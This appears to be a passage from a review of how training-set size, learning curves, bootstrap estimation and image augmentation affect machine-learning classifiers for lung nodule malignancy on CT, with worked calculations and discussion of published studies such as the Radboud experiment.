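Wagner and colleagues concluded that a small training set lowers average performance, while the size of the test set accounts for most of the random variation in a measured score. This suggests adding spare cases to the test set when the aim is a precise measurement. *A general model for finite-sample effects in training and testing* (Beiden, Maloof and Wagner, 2003) found that this advice has "only narrow applicability". When researchers compare two algorithms, the training set is more often the main source of uncertainty.

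The same three researchers had described such an experiment a year earlier in *Analysis of Competing Classifiers using Components of Variance of ROC Accuracy Measures* (Maloof, Beiden and Wagner, 2002). They created cases with nine features and compared pairs of algorithms on them. In each trial they drew ten training sets and one test set, trained both algorithms on every training set, and scored all the results on the same test set. They ran 300 trials for each condition, with 100, 200 or 400 training cases per class and a quarter as many test cases.

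With 100 training and 25 test cases per class, and fairly well separated classes, the choice of test cases made a single algorithm's AUC vary by about 0.054 (one standard deviation), and the choice of training cases made it vary by about 0.041. The earlier theory had predicted that the test set would have the larger effect. For the difference in AUC between two algorithms, the training set had the larger effect.

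The reason is that both algorithms are tested on the same cases. If the test set includes several very faint cancers, both scores fall, and subtracting one from the other removes most of the effect. An unusual training set can lower one algorithm's score and barely change the other's, so subtraction does not remove its effect. Maloof and colleagues found exceptions when samples were small and the classes overlapped heavily. These conditions are common in lung cancer research, so researchers in that field cannot safely ignore either source of error.

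Many studies compare networks after training each method only once, on one training set. If one network scores 0.84 and the other 0.82 on the same test cases, a large enough test set can make that gap statistically significant. But this shows only that the first trained network is better than the second, not that the first *method* would do better again with a different few hundred training nodules. To find that out, developers have to train both methods repeatedly on different samples.

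Dodd and colleagues expected this uncertainty to shrink as training sets grew and each new case added less. They could not say when that would happen for lung nodules, and cited a standard textbook's view that it is too difficult to give a general rule for how much training data is enough. The amount needed depends on how complex the algorithm is and how clearly the classes differ. They recommended running a pilot study to measure the sources of variation, then calculating the sample size needed.

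### Getting more from the same cases

Cross-validation, described in the first section, uses every case for testing. Its estimates are nearly right on average, but with few cases they vary a lot from one sample to another. An alternative, the bootstrap, draws *N* cases at random from a set of *N*, putting each one back before the next draw, so some cases appear several times and others not at all. On average, about 63.2% of the cases appear at least once. The bootstrap trains a model on the drawn cases, tests it on the rest, and repeats the procedure many times.

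Testing on the left-out cases underestimates performance because each round trains on fewer distinct cases than are available, while testing on the training cases overestimates it. The "0.632 bootstrap" takes a weighted average of the two scores. For example, AUCs of 0.96 on training cases and 0.80 on left-out cases give 0.368 × 0.96 + 0.632 × 0.80 = 0.86.

This mixture gives too high an estimate when a classifier memorises its training cases completely. If the features are useless, such a classifier scores 1.0 on the training cases and 0.5 on the left-out cases, so the mixture gives 0.68 even though the classifier is no better than chance. The "0.632+" version measures how badly the classifier has overfitted and gives more weight to the left-out cases, which brings the estimate in this example back to 0.5.

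Efron and Tibshirani (1997) tested the 0.632+ version in 24 simulation experiments. In one with only 20 cases, its typical error was 80% as large as that of cross-validation, a result they describe as fairly representative of the series. If errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, that improvement is equivalent to having about 50% more cases.

In *Classifier performance prediction for computer-aided diagnosis using a limited dataset* (2008), Sahiner, Chan and colleagues compared five ways of predicting a linear discriminant's true AUC. They trained it on simulated data with 25 to 60 abnormal cases and 3 to 15 features, and ran 1,000 experiments for each condition. With many features and few cases, the 0.632 and 0.632+ bootstraps gave the closest predictions. The 0.632+ version had the smallest systematic error of the three bootstraps tested. This is good evidence about linear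 classifiers on data with a bell-shaped distribution. Bootstrapping is often impractical for deep networks, since 200 rounds mean training the network 200 times.

Beiden and colleagues also favoured a bootstrap over cross-validation, but their reason was that it measures how much a system's performance changes from one training sample to another. When patients have several nodules, the bootstrap should draw whole patients rather than individual nodules, as Dodd and colleagues explain.

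Some researchers misuse the bootstrap by enlarging a dataset before splitting it. In *Machine Learning Applied to Montreal Cognitive Assessment Subdomains for Differential Diagnosis* (2026), a study of movement disorders, resampling expanded 64 patients to 220 records, an average of 3.4 copies each. Reported performance rose sharply for every model because copies of the same patient's record appeared in both the training and test sets. The same data leakage occurs when image slices from one patient are divided between the two sets.

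### Why deep networks can work at all

Large networks often do well on new cases even when they have far more weights than training examples, and older theory based on parameter counts does not explain why. That theory predicts that a deep network would do badly on lung nodules, because one with ten million weights would have about 18,000 for each of LUNA25's 555 malignant nodules. Such networks can memorise their training data, as Yagis and colleagues showed with randomly labelled brain scans.

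The way training arrives at a solution partly explains why a model can give sensible answers after learning from few cases. When weights outnumber cases, many different settings fit the training data perfectly. Suppose a formula has two weights and a single training case, in which both features equal 1 and the correct output is 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit, including 0.5 and 0.5, or 101 and −100. Training that starts from zero and takes small steps downhill ends at 0.5 and 0.5. If a new case has features of 1 and 1.1, those weights give a sensible 1.05, while 101 and −100 give −9. The training procedure tends to find small weights even though it isn't explicitly set up to do so, and small weights tend to give smoother formulas.

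This preference also helps explain "double descent", a pattern that Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named in 2019. As a model gains weights, its error on new cases first falls and then rises, as the older theory predicts. The error peaks when the model has just enough weights to fit every training case, because almost no alternative solutions exist at that point and the one that fits may require extreme weights. With many more weights, smoother solutions become available and the error falls again.

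The design of a convolutional network also limits what it can learn. A 3 × 3 × 3 filter has only 27 weights, and the network reuses them across the scan, so it doesn't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each part of the lung.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how badly a modern method will overfit, and tree-based methods are a less extreme example of this. Random forests and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, generally performed best in the simulations of the radiomics study with 168 features. These models can be very complex, but a random forest averages many trees, so their individual errors partly cancel.

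A preference for small weights does not remove the need for annotated cases. Mathematicians understand this preference well in linear models but only partly in deep networks. It also does not help a model distinguish a real sign of cancer from an equally simple pattern unrelated to the disease, such as a difference between scanners.

### Power laws and their limits

For deep networks, researchers usually replace the 1/*N* rule with a more general curve, a power law:

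$$\text{error}(N) = a + bN^{-c}$$

The constant *a* is the error that remains with unlimited data, and *c* sets how quickly the rest shrinks as cases are added. The older rule is the special case *c* = 1, with the error measured as 1 − AUC. Halving the removable part of the error takes twice as many cases if *c* is 1, four times as many if it is 0.5, and 16 times as many if it is 0.25. In the last case, a developer starting with LUNA25's 555 malignant nodules would need 8,880, more than seven times the number of located cancers in the main public collections.

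The slower rates are realistic. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness and colleagues (2017) measured such curves for networks that handled language, speech and photographs, and found values of *c* between 0.07 and 0.35. Those tasks differ from analyzing lung nodules, and no theory yet predicts *c* for CT, so researchers have to measure the curve by training on different numbers of nodules.

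In principle, a developer could fit the curve to a small study and use it to predict the result of a larger one. Basavanhally, Viswanath and Madabhushi (2015) tried this for breast and prostate cancer in *Predicting Classifier Performance with Limited Training Data*. They trained classifiers on repeated random samples, extrapolated the error rates, and compared the predictions with results from a larger dataset.

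Small measurement errors can greatly change the extrapolated ceiling. The flexible classifier in the earlier example had AUCs of 0.80, 0.84 and 0.86 with 100, 200 and 400 cases per class, which gives a ceiling of 0.88. If the last AUC had been 0.87, the best-fitting power law would have had a ceiling of 0.96, and if it had been 0.85, the ceiling would have been barely above 0.85. A change of 0.01 can therefore make collecting more data look very worthwhile or nearly pointless, and the standard error in the test with 59 cancers was much larger, at 0.036. Averaging over many random training samples reduces the noise, but if every sample is evaluated on the same small test set, the error from that test set remains.

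### How simulated cases differ from CT scans

The classic simulations start from a few features with simple statistical properties. A network that reads CT images must find its own features among millions of pixels, and the useful ones may be rare, skewed or correlated. The radiomics study was somewhat more realistic because it built its simulated cases from measurements of real CT images, reconstructed with two different methods. But its software still set the relationship between features and outcome, so the study could not show how strongly those features predict cancer in patients.

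Simulated cases also have labels that are known to be correct, whereas many lung labels are opinions, as the previous section described. If a test set has equal numbers of cancers and benign nodules and a random 10% of the labels in each group are wrong, a system with a true AUC of 0.88 will score about 0.80, and a larger test set will only measure the wrong value more precisely. Labeling mistakes that follow a pattern can do more harm. Dodd and colleagues describe a study of three chest X-ray methods in which a panel of readers decided the correct diagnoses. Any of the three methods could come out best, usually with statistical significance, depending on the rule for settling the panel's disagreements. They also cite a simulation in which researchers without any independently confirmed diagnoses needed about 25 times as many subjects for the same precision. By that estimate, 100 cases with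 a confirmed diagnosis measure a system's accuracy about as precisely as 2,500 without one, although statistical methods that combine the two kinds of case do better.

Most of these simulations also draw training and test cases from the same population, and the formulas for standard errors and learning curves depend on that assumption. In practice, a system may be trained on American screening scans from 2002, then used to read scans from a new machine in another country. Suppose its true AUC is 0.88 at the first source and 0.78 at the second. Quadrupling the number of test cases from the first source would halve the uncertainty around 0.88 but would not reveal the lower AUC at the second.

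## Experiments that vary the number of training nodules

To measure how much extra labelled nodules improve accuracy, researchers train the same network several times on random subsets of one training set, for example 10%, 20% and so on up to all of it. They test every version on the same separate cases and plot a learning curve of accuracy against the number of training nodules. They keep the network's design and training procedure fixed so that only the number of nodules can explain a change in accuracy.

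Chance affects which nodules land in a small subset, so a careful experimenter draws several subsets of each size. *JECT* (2026), which presents a network for chest CT, describes five subsets of patients at each size. The researchers fitted the network's final layer three times on each subset and combined the results. They estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping the test patients, using the same resamples for every network they compared. This repetition takes little computing when only the final layer changes. Retraining a whole network 15 times at every size takes far more, and many learning curves are based on a single run per size.

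### The Radboud study

Bogdan Obreja, Colin Jacobs and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands ran this experiment for nodule malignancy and published it in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2026. They used 16,077 annotated NLST nodules, according to *Model Predicts Lung Nodule Risk with Fewer Data*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America. The group had already used the same nodules, 1,249 of them malignant, for *Deep Learning for Malignancy Risk Estimation of Pulmonary Nodules* (2021).

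The 2026 model combines a 2D convolutional network, which detects fine detail within slices of the nodule, with a 3D one, which captures the nodule's whole volume. Obreja told RSNA that the combination improves performance and makes the predictions less variable.

The test set was 59 cancers and 118 benign nodules of similar size from DLCST, the Danish trial, which had supplied no training data. Eleven clinicians also scored these nodules: four thoracic radiologists, five radiology residents and two lung physicians. Matching for size makes the test much harder because a program can't do well just by calling big nodules cancer. The group's 2021 model had an AUC of 0.96 when the benign nodules were chosen at random and 0.86 when they matched the cancers in size.

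The team presented its first results at a conference in 2024. It set aside a fifth of the NLST nodules for internal validation and drew the subsets from the rest, keeping the share of cancers at about 7.8%. The counts below for 10%, 20% and 30% are calculated from those proportions.

| Share of training set | Malignant nodules | Benign nodules | AUC on the Danish nodules | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
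| 10% | about 100 | about 1,190 | 0.74 | 0.67–0.82 |
| 20% | about 200 | about 2,370 | 0.79 | 0.72–0.85 |
| 30% | about 300 | about 3,560 | 0.81 | 0.74–0.87 |
| 60% | 602 | 7,112 | 0.82 | 0.75–0.88 |

At 60% the team judged that performance had saturated. The clinicians' average AUC was also 0.82.

The 20% subset contains about 200 cancers. A developer who used only the Duke collection would start at roughly this point on the curve, or near the 10% subset after excluding patients with less than a year of follow-up.

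The plateau is at a different point in the journal version. RSNA reports that the model matched its full-data performance when it had at least 80% of the data, which is 800 to 1,000 cancers, depending on whether the percentage refers to the nodules left for training or to all 16,077. The article first describes the model as reaching clinician-level accuracy with 20% of the data, but later describes it only as doing "nearly as well" as the clinicians. The second description fits the conference figures better, since 0.79 is a little below 0.82.

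A plateau at 60% and one at 80% are compatible if the curve is still rising very slowly at both points. The 1/*N* rule from the previous section describes the conference results well. A line through the first two scores gives AUC = 0.84 − 10/*N*, where *N* is the number of cancers. This formula predicts 0.807 for 300 cancers and 0.823 for 602, against measured values of 0.81 and 0.82, and it predicts 0.830 for the full set of roughly 1,000 training cancers. The expected gain between 600 and 1,000 cancers is therefore less than 0.01, so a slightly different network or statistical test could easily shift the point at which the curve seems to flatten.

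### What a test with 59 cancers can show

A gain of 0.01 is far too small for this test to detect, because each of the 59 cancers contributes up to 1/59, or 0.017, to the AUC. If two cancers went from scoring above every benign nodule to scoring below all of them, the AUC would fall by 0.034, more than the difference between 0.79 and 0.82.

The intervals for those two scores overlap almost completely, but the overlap exaggerates the uncertainty about their difference because both versions scored the same nodules. Assuming a correlation of 0.8 between the two AUCs, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.024, and its 95% interval would run from −0.02 to 0.08. The test therefore does not show whether going from 200 to 600 cancers helped. The evidence for the rise from 0.74 to 0.82 is stronger, because under the same assumption its interval would run from 0.03 to 0.13.

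These calculations still leave out the error that comes from which nodules happened to go into each training subset. The published intervals are about as wide as the standard formula gives for the choice of test nodules alone, so they don't include this error. It matters most at 10%, where the network was trained on only about 100 cancers.

An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.03 would require about five times as many test cases, or roughly 300 cancers and 600 benign nodules. The Danish trial is too small for this, with only 65 malignant nodules among its 883. The same research group has since assembled a larger size-matched test from three European trials, with 180 malignant and 360 benign nodules. Antonissen, Venkadesh and colleagues (2025) report an AUC of 0.79 on it in *External test of a deep learning algorithm for pulmonary nodule malignancy risk*. Their model was trained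 on all 16,077 nodules, as RSNA's *Deep Learning Model Estimates Cancer Risk of Lung Nodules* confirms, yet it scored no higher on these patients than the model trained on 20% of them did on the Danish patients. The choice of test patients can therefore change an AUC as much as a fivefold change in training data, so a result such as "200 cancers give 0.79" applies only to the test on which it was measured.

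How a team draws the subsets can also flatten a curve. As in LUNA25, some of the 1,249 malignant nodules are probably the same tumour scanned a year apart. If the 1,000 malignant training nodules were two views each of 500 tumours, and the team drew nodules at random without regard to patient, the 60% subset would already include about 420 of the tumours. The remaining 400 malignant nodules would add only about 80 new tumours, so the curve would level off even if adding new patients would still improve performance.

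### Archer's commentary and the lowest possible error

Kellie Archer, a biostatistician at Ohio State University, argued in a commentary accompanying the study that the model's imaging features were good enough for it to reach the Bayes error rate, the lowest error that any classifier could achieve with the same information. Suppose 30 of every 100 nodules that look identical are cancers. A program does best by calling them all benign, and it will be wrong about 30 of them however many nodules it trained on. If the Radboud model had reached that limit, more data of the same kind would not make it more accurate.

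The learning curve is weak evidence for such a strong claim. A flat curve means that one network has stopped improving measurably on one test, either because there is no more information to learn or because the network cannot use what remains. The group's earlier work suggests the second explanation. Their 2021 model, which had the same NLST nodules to learn from, had an AUC of 0.86 (interval 0.80 to 0.91) on almost the same set of size-matched Danish nodules (175 rather than 177). The difference between 0.82 and 0.86 could be due to chance, but the higher score makes it hard to call 0.82 the best possible result.

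Programs can also improve beyond the level of clinicians. In the LUNA25 contest, which Peeters and colleagues describe, the best program had an AUC of 0.78 on nodules of 5 to 15 mm, against an average of 0.70 for 65 radiologists. The contestants had access to 555 malignant training nodules, slightly fewer than the number at which the Radboud curve seemed to level off. The radiologists could rate risk only as low, intermediate or high, and such a coarse scale tends to lower an AUC. But at the radiologists' own cut-off, the program found the same share of cancers with 20% fewer false positives.

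The lowest possible error also depends on the network's input. A nodule that looks ambiguous on one scan may be less so when compared with a scan from the previous year, because growth suggests cancer. *Prior CT Improves Deep Learning for Malignancy Risk Estimation* (2023) describes a network that uses both scans. It was trained on 10,508 nodules, only 422 of them malignant, and outperformed a network that used a single scan, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Using AI with prior LDCT exams improves lung nodule assessment*. The two test sets were small, with 43 and 42 cancers. Still, when performance plateaus, adding a second scan of the same patient may be an easier way to improve it than adding another thousand nodules.

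Archer's other point is better supported. She stressed that "these results held for this particular AI model" and may not apply to others, because performance depends heavily on the features a model uses. This is consistent with the simulations in the previous section, where a flexible classifier needed more cases than a simple one to reach its best performance. A larger network might have done worse than the Radboud model with 200 cancers but better with 1,000.

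### Detection and other tasks

Nodule detection on the LUNA25 collection was still clearly improving at the largest training set tested. In *Scale-Aware Curriculum Learning for Data-Efficient Lung Nodule Detection with YOLOv11*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained YOLOv11, a general-purpose object detector, on single slices from the collection. Their measure, mAP50, is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, averaged over all levels of sensitivity. A box is correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover.

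The team also tried a training schedule that moves from easy slices to hard ones and adapts its length to the size of the training set. The scan counts below are the stated percentages of 3,255 scans.

| Share of training set | Scans | mAP50, ordinary training | mAP50, adaptive schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 330 | 53.2 | 55.6 |
| 20% | about 650 | 57.4 | 59.5 |
| 50% | about 1,630 | 64.2 | 65.5 |
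| 100% | 3,255 | 67.2 | 69.1 |

With ordinary training, doubling the data from 10% to 20% added 4.3 points, and doubling it from 50% to 100% added 3.0. The gains shrank, but performance did not plateau. At the 10% level, the better schedule added 2.4 points, about as much as using 50% more scans. Sensitivity at the detector's working threshold rose from 46% with the smallest training set to 59% with the full set, so the detector still missed many nodules.

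Part of the rise may be an artefact. Luo and colleagues say they split the data by patient, but they count 4,069 patients, while LUNA25 has 4,069 scans of 2,120 people. If they split by scan instead, many people in the test set would also have a scan from another year in the training set. When a person in the test set had a second scan, the chance that it was available for training would be 80% with the full training set and 8% with the smallest subset. The larger training sets would then benefit from data leakage as well as from new examples, and the true curve would be flatter than the measured one.

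Even so, detection plausibly keeps improving for longer as scans are added, because each scan contains new vessels and scars that a detector must learn to reject.

Chest findings differ in how many labels they need. *A computationally frugal open-source foundation model for thoracic disease detection* (2025) tested a pre-trained network called TANGERINE with 10%, 40% and 100% of the labelled data for several tasks. For early scarring of the lung, TANGERINE with 10% of the labels outperformed every other network trained with all of them. For cancer in the SUMMIT screening study, it outperformed one other network when both had 40% of the labels, but the difference was no longer significant when both had all of them. Scarring spreads through much of the lung, while an early cancer is tiny, which may be why the cancer task needs more labels. A comparison of two networks at one training size may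 therefore not hold at another.

AUCs are not comparable between learning curves that use different kinds of label. *Foundation model for cancer imaging biomarkers* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.944 on 170 test nodules after training on 507 nodules from LUNA16, far above the 0.82 that the Radboud model reached after training on more than 7,000. But the malignancy labels for LUNA16 scans are radiologists' ratings, which a network can predict more easily than a diagnosis from tissue. The study's smaller runs, with 254 and about 100 nodules, are therefore weak evidence of how many proven cancers a developer needs.

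### Rare nodules

Average performance over all nodules can level off while accuracy on uncommon types remains poor. Jacobs expects further gains from rare cases, such as nodules in the airways and atypical cystic nodules, which are associated with air-filled spaces. If one cancer in 50 were cystic, the 20% subset would contain about four such cases and the full training set about 20. The extra examples might help a great deal with cystic cancers, but the Danish test would contain only about one, so its AUC would hardly change.

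No published learning curve for lung nodules tracks these types separately, and the test sets are too small to do so. *Performance of a screening-trained DL model for pulmonary nodule malignancy estimation* tested its model on 408 nodules from routine care. Only 19 were part-solid, and two of those were malignant. No part-solid nodules remained after the researchers matched benign and malignant nodules by size.

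A kidney study suggests how performance on a rare type of nodule might change as the training set grows. In *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026), researchers trained a network on 5% to 100% of their CT examinations, with three runs at each size. The AUC for recognising a kidney with a cyst, which is common, rose from about 0.55 to about 0.80 and was still rising at the largest size. When the network had to find and classify individual lesions, its score for cysts rose from near zero to 0.15, while its score for the much rarer solid lesions stayed close to zero throughout. The researchers attribute this to the shortage of solid lesions in the training set and recommend collecting more of them specifically. The same arithmetic applies to lung images, where doubling a random sample that contains three examples of a rare type yields only about six.

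Hospitals can deliberately look for rare types of nodule. Hendrix, Hendrix and Scholten (2025) used a language model to search written radiology reports for nodules in the airways. On a test set, it found 89% of the reports that mentioned an airway nodule, and 94% of the reports it picked out did mention one. A search like this takes little work compared with reading scans one by one, though someone still has to mark the nodule and find out whether it was cancer.

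### Number against variety

In comments to RSNA, Obreja concluded from the flattening curve that, for lung cancer screening, money may be better spent on scans from different populations and scanners, and on rare or difficult cases, than on large volumes of similar data. He and his colleagues add that the right amount of data depends heavily on the task. The advice is sensible, but the experiment supports only half of it. Adding more nodules of the same mixture brought little measurable gain. The team did not add nodules from other populations or scanners, so it did not measure how much variety would help.

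The small subsets were also varied. Archer points out that the training nodules came from 33 sites and 22 different scanners made by four manufacturers. A random subset keeps most of that range. If the sites had contributed equally, a random draw of 100 cancers would miss only one or two of them, and a draw of 200 would probably miss none. A single hospital that collects 200 cancers, about as many as the 20% subset contains, gets less variety because it has one group of patients, perhaps two or three scanners, and its own habits in setting them.

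The study suggests that 200 *varied* cancers can train a useful model, and a small research group can obtain varied cancers by downloading LUNA25. It does not suggest that 200 cancers from the group's own hospital would work as well on Danish patients. To find out, researchers would have to train models on 200 cancers from one site, then 200 from five sites, then 200 from all 33.

Richer labels may also substitute for a larger number of nodules. *Vision-language model-based semantic-guided imaging biomarker for lung nodule malignancy prediction* presents a model trained on nodules and descriptions of their features. It performed comparably to or better than image-only models trained on tens of thousands of cases, using about a tenth as many. Descriptions identify the aspects of a nodule that a radiologist considers relevant, whereas a network given only a label of 0 or 1 must infer them.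 However, the model also started from a network already trained on pairs of pictures and text, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of the descriptions from that of the earlier training.

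## Experiments with augmented and synthetic images

Collecting images of another hundred proven cancers takes years, so developers also try to make more training images from the patients they already have. Simple augmentation alters real images, for example by rotating them. Generative augmentation uses a second network to produce artificial nodules. Developers have to split patients into training and test sets before doing either, so that images derived from test patients don't end up in the training set.

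### Simple changes to real images

Turning a scan upside down does not change whether a nodule is cancerous, but an untrained network has no built-in rule for this. With few cases, it may learn an accidental link between malignancy and the direction in which a nodule points. If the training set shows each nodule in many orientations with the same label, direction no longer predicts the label, so relying on it no longer lowers the error. A cube of CT data has 24 right-angle orientations, or 48 with mirror images, so one nodule can supply 48 training images.

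| Change | What the network learns to ignore | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Flip or rotation | Direction | Distorted shape if slices are thicker than the picture elements |
| Scaling | Exact size | Size is a sign of cancer |
| Brightness, contrast or noise | Scanner and settings | Density helps to separate benign from malignant nodules |
| Blurring | Sharpness of the scan | Loss of the spiky edges typical of some cancers |
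| Erasing a block (Cutout) | The absence of any single part | The block may cover the nodule |
| Mixing two scans (Mixup, CutMix) | Quirks of single cases | Impossible anatomy and misleading labels |

Scaling and brightness changes are the riskiest for diagnosis, because size and density both help indicate whether a nodule is malignant. Goyal, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *A Diffusion-Driven Fine-Grained Nodule Synthesis Framework for Enhanced Lung Nodule Detection*, note that calcium, which looks very bright, is often a sign of a benign nodule. Enlarging an 8 mm nodule by 25% makes it 10 mm across and nearly doubles its volume, but its label stays the same. A classifier trained on many such copies gives too little weight to size. The same change is useful for training a detector, which has to find nodules of every size.

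CT brightness is measured in Hounsfield units, a fixed scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. Adding 20 units to a scan imitates a small difference between scanners, but adding 500 could make a hazy nodule look almost solid.

Even rotating a scan can distort a nodule's shape. On a scan with elements 0.7 mm wide and slices 1 mm apart, an 8 mm nodule is about 11 elements wide and 8 slices deep. Turning it on its side without correction makes it 8 elements wide and 11 slices deep, or 5.6 by 11 mm. Developers avoid this by first converting the scan to cubic elements.

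Mixup averages two scans and their labels. A blend of 70% cancer and 30% benign nodule gets the label 0.7, which discourages the network from giving extreme scores on weak evidence. CutMix pastes a block of one scan into another and sets the label by each scan's share of the volume. If a block from the benign scan covers 30% of the cancer scan and hides the whole tumour, the label is still 0.7, although no cancer is visible.

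### How a network produces a nodule

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has two networks, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that scores how real they look. Onishi, Teramoto and colleagues (2019) gave an early lung example in *Automated Pulmonary Nodule Classification in Computed Tomography Images*. They studied 60 patients from one Japanese hospital, 33 with cancer and 27 with benign nodules, all with a biopsy result.

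Onishi and colleagues used a generator that turned 100 random numbers into a picture of 64 by 64 pixels. Early in training, such pictures are noise. In a standard GAN, training adjusts the discriminator's weights to bring its scores closer to 1 for real pictures and 0 for generated ones. It adjusts the generator's weights to raise the discriminator's score for generated pictures. If a generated picture scores 0.2, the generator's error is −ln 0.2 = 1.61, and at a score of 0.3 it falls to 1.20. After many alternating rounds, the pictures resemble nodules. However, a generator may produce only near-copies of a few high-scoring pictures. To reduce this problem, Onishi and colleagues used a variant with a different error formula. They also trained separate generators for benign and malignant nodules so that every picture came with a label.

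A classifier trained first on generated images and then on real ones reached an AUC of 0.841, compared with 0.622 when neither generated images nor simple augmentation was used. The reported percentages correspond to 49 of 60 nodules classified correctly, up from 33. Simple augmentation alone apparently reached 42, so the generated images accounted for about seven more.

The experiment was promising but weak. The team used the same patients to choose the best of five quantities of generated images and to calculate the final score. Accuracy fell when they increased the number of generated images from 60,000 to 80,000. They had no patients from another hospital, and they do not state clearly whether they trained new generators for each round of cross-validation. If they trained the generators on all 60 patients, the training data included every test nodule.

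Most recent work uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. During training, the software mixes random noise ε into a real image *z*₀:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

The number ᾱ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, when almost nothing but noise remains. If ᾱ is 0.25, the original value of one element is 0.8 and the noise is −0.3, the mixture is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.866 × 0.3 = 0.14. The network learns to predict the noise from the mixture, and once the noise is known, the original value of 0.8 can be calculated. To create a new image, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, and different starting noise produces a different image.

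Kannan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Lung Nodule Synthesis via Histogram-Regularized Latent Diffusion Models*, describe how to put a chosen nodule into a healthy scan:

1. The software picks a position inside the lung.
2. It places a mask there, which marks the elements that will belong to the nodule. The mask comes from a library of real nodule shapes and fixes the nodule's place, size and outline.
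3. The network receives a label for the type (solid, part-solid or ground-glass, the hazy kind) and a histogram, which gives the share of the nodule's elements in each of 40 density ranges.
4. The software fills the masked area with noise and removes it step by step. After each step it restores the original scan outside the mask, so the rest of the lung stays the same.

Kannan and colleagues also used the histogram during training, adding a penalty for any difference between the histograms of the generated and real nodules. Without this penalty, a network that only has to match each element tends to produce averages, so a part-solid nodule may appear as an even grey blur without its dense core. The whole process runs on a compressed version of the scan to reduce computation.

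### Seven methods on the same 253 people

In *Data augmented lung cancer prediction framework*, Jiang and Manem (2025) compared simple and generative augmentation methods on NLST participants. They trained on 150 people, 49 with cancer, and tested on another 103, 32 with cancer. The five simple methods were flips with right-angle rotations, random combinations of many changes (RandAugment), Mixup, Cutout and CutMix. The two generative methods were a diffusion model, Med-DDPM, and a GAN, HA-GAN. The researchers trained both generators only on the 150 training participants. They tried every method with ten 3D networks and repeated each training run ten times.

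Flips and rotations gave the highest average AUC, 0.832, more than 0.02 above the average without augmentation. Cutout gave the lowest of the simple methods, 0.794. CutMix was the most consistent, with average relative gains of 1.1% in accuracy, 1.2% in AUC and 3.3% in the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of cancer calls that are correct. The benefit depended heavily on the network. MobileNetV2, a small network, achieved the best single AUC, 0.872, with a simple method, 7.6% better than its score of about 0.81 without augmentation.

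The diffusion model achieved its best average AUC, 0.808, when it supplied 52 synthetic cancers to balance the two classes. The AUC fell as the team added more. With over 1,000 synthetic nodules, accuracy and F1 dropped below their levels without augmentation. HA-GAN did worse than no augmentation in almost every setting.

These differences are small for a test with 32 cancers. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives one network's AUC a standard error of about 0.048, which is larger than the 0.037 gap between the best and worst simple methods. The comparison is more precise than that because all the methods were scored on the same patients, but the published intervals include only the variation from repeated training, not from the choice of patients. Jiang and Manem also report accuracy and F1 from the training epoch with the highest AUC. They describe no separate set of patients for choosing that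 epoch, so the scores are probably too high for every method.

The simple methods included repeated copies of the cancer cases to balance the classes and the baseline did not, so some of their gain over the baseline may come from balancing. The fairest comparison is between flips and rotations, at 0.832, and the diffusion model, at 0.808, since both had 101 cancer and 101 benign images. It gives no reason to prefer the diffusion model, which takes far more computation, when that model has only the same 150 people to learn from.

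### Do generated images contain anything new?

Jiang and Manem's generators learned from 49 people with cancer, and no quantity of synthetic images adds a fiftieth. Information theory states this limit as the data processing inequality. Let *W* be the facts about lung cancer that a developer wants to learn, *D* the real training scans and *S* the synthetic images based on them. Then

$$I(W;S) \le I(W;D)$$

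where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. If the software makes *S* from nothing but *D* and random numbers, *S* cannot reveal more about lung cancer than *D* does. A generator trained on one cancer with an air-filled cyst can produce variations on that one, but it has no evidence of how such cancers differ between patients.

*Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026), which studies measurements over time, applies the inequality to augmentation and concludes that the benefit "cannot be an information gain". It attributes the gains that do occur to the generator, which smooths out chance variation in the sample but introduces some systematic error. More synthetic samples cannot remove that error, so the improvement levels off.

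Training on *S* as well as *D* can still help, because a network does not extract all the information in its training cases. Flips and rotations differ slightly because they add information that is absent from the scans, which is the developer's knowledge that direction does not matter.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation*, measured how much generated images improve a classifier when the generator sees only the classifier's own training set. On microscope images of blood cells, adding four synthetic images for every real one raised accuracy from 97.8% to 98.6%. They also fitted formulas to estimate how many synthetic images would match a given number of extra real ones. Starting from 5,000 everyday photographs in ten classes, it would take about 6,700 synthetic images to match another 5,000 real ones, and about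 23,800 to match another 10,000. For a more varied collection of 26,000 photographs, it would take about 850,000 to match another 26,000. The generated images in that collection were also less diverse than the real photographs, scoring 1.17 against 2.09. The exact ratios do not carry over to CT, but the rapidly shrinking benefit of extra images fits what Jiang and Manem found.

Other medical results are mixed at best. In *Using Synthetic Images to Augment Small Medical Image Datasets* (2025), adding GAN images to small sets of brain scans did not improve results, and adding many sometimes made results worse. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) found no reliable benefit from adding 4,000 synthetic chest X-rays to 1,000 real ones.

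Defenders of synthetic images reasonably reply that the inequality applies only when the generator was trained on no other data. A generator trained on thousands of other people's scans can add information about anatomy and nodule texture that a small hospital's own data lacks. But the outside data has to be relevant. When Wang and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 3, a general-purpose image generator, for named types of blood cell, the images looked little like the real cells.

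A generator can also correct a biased training set. In *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026), researchers deliberately linked fluid around the lungs to the patient's sex in a set of chest X-rays. They then added one synthetic image for each real one, with the proportions reversed, which made sex a less useful clue. The classifier improved at every level of bias they tried.

### Generators trained on other scans

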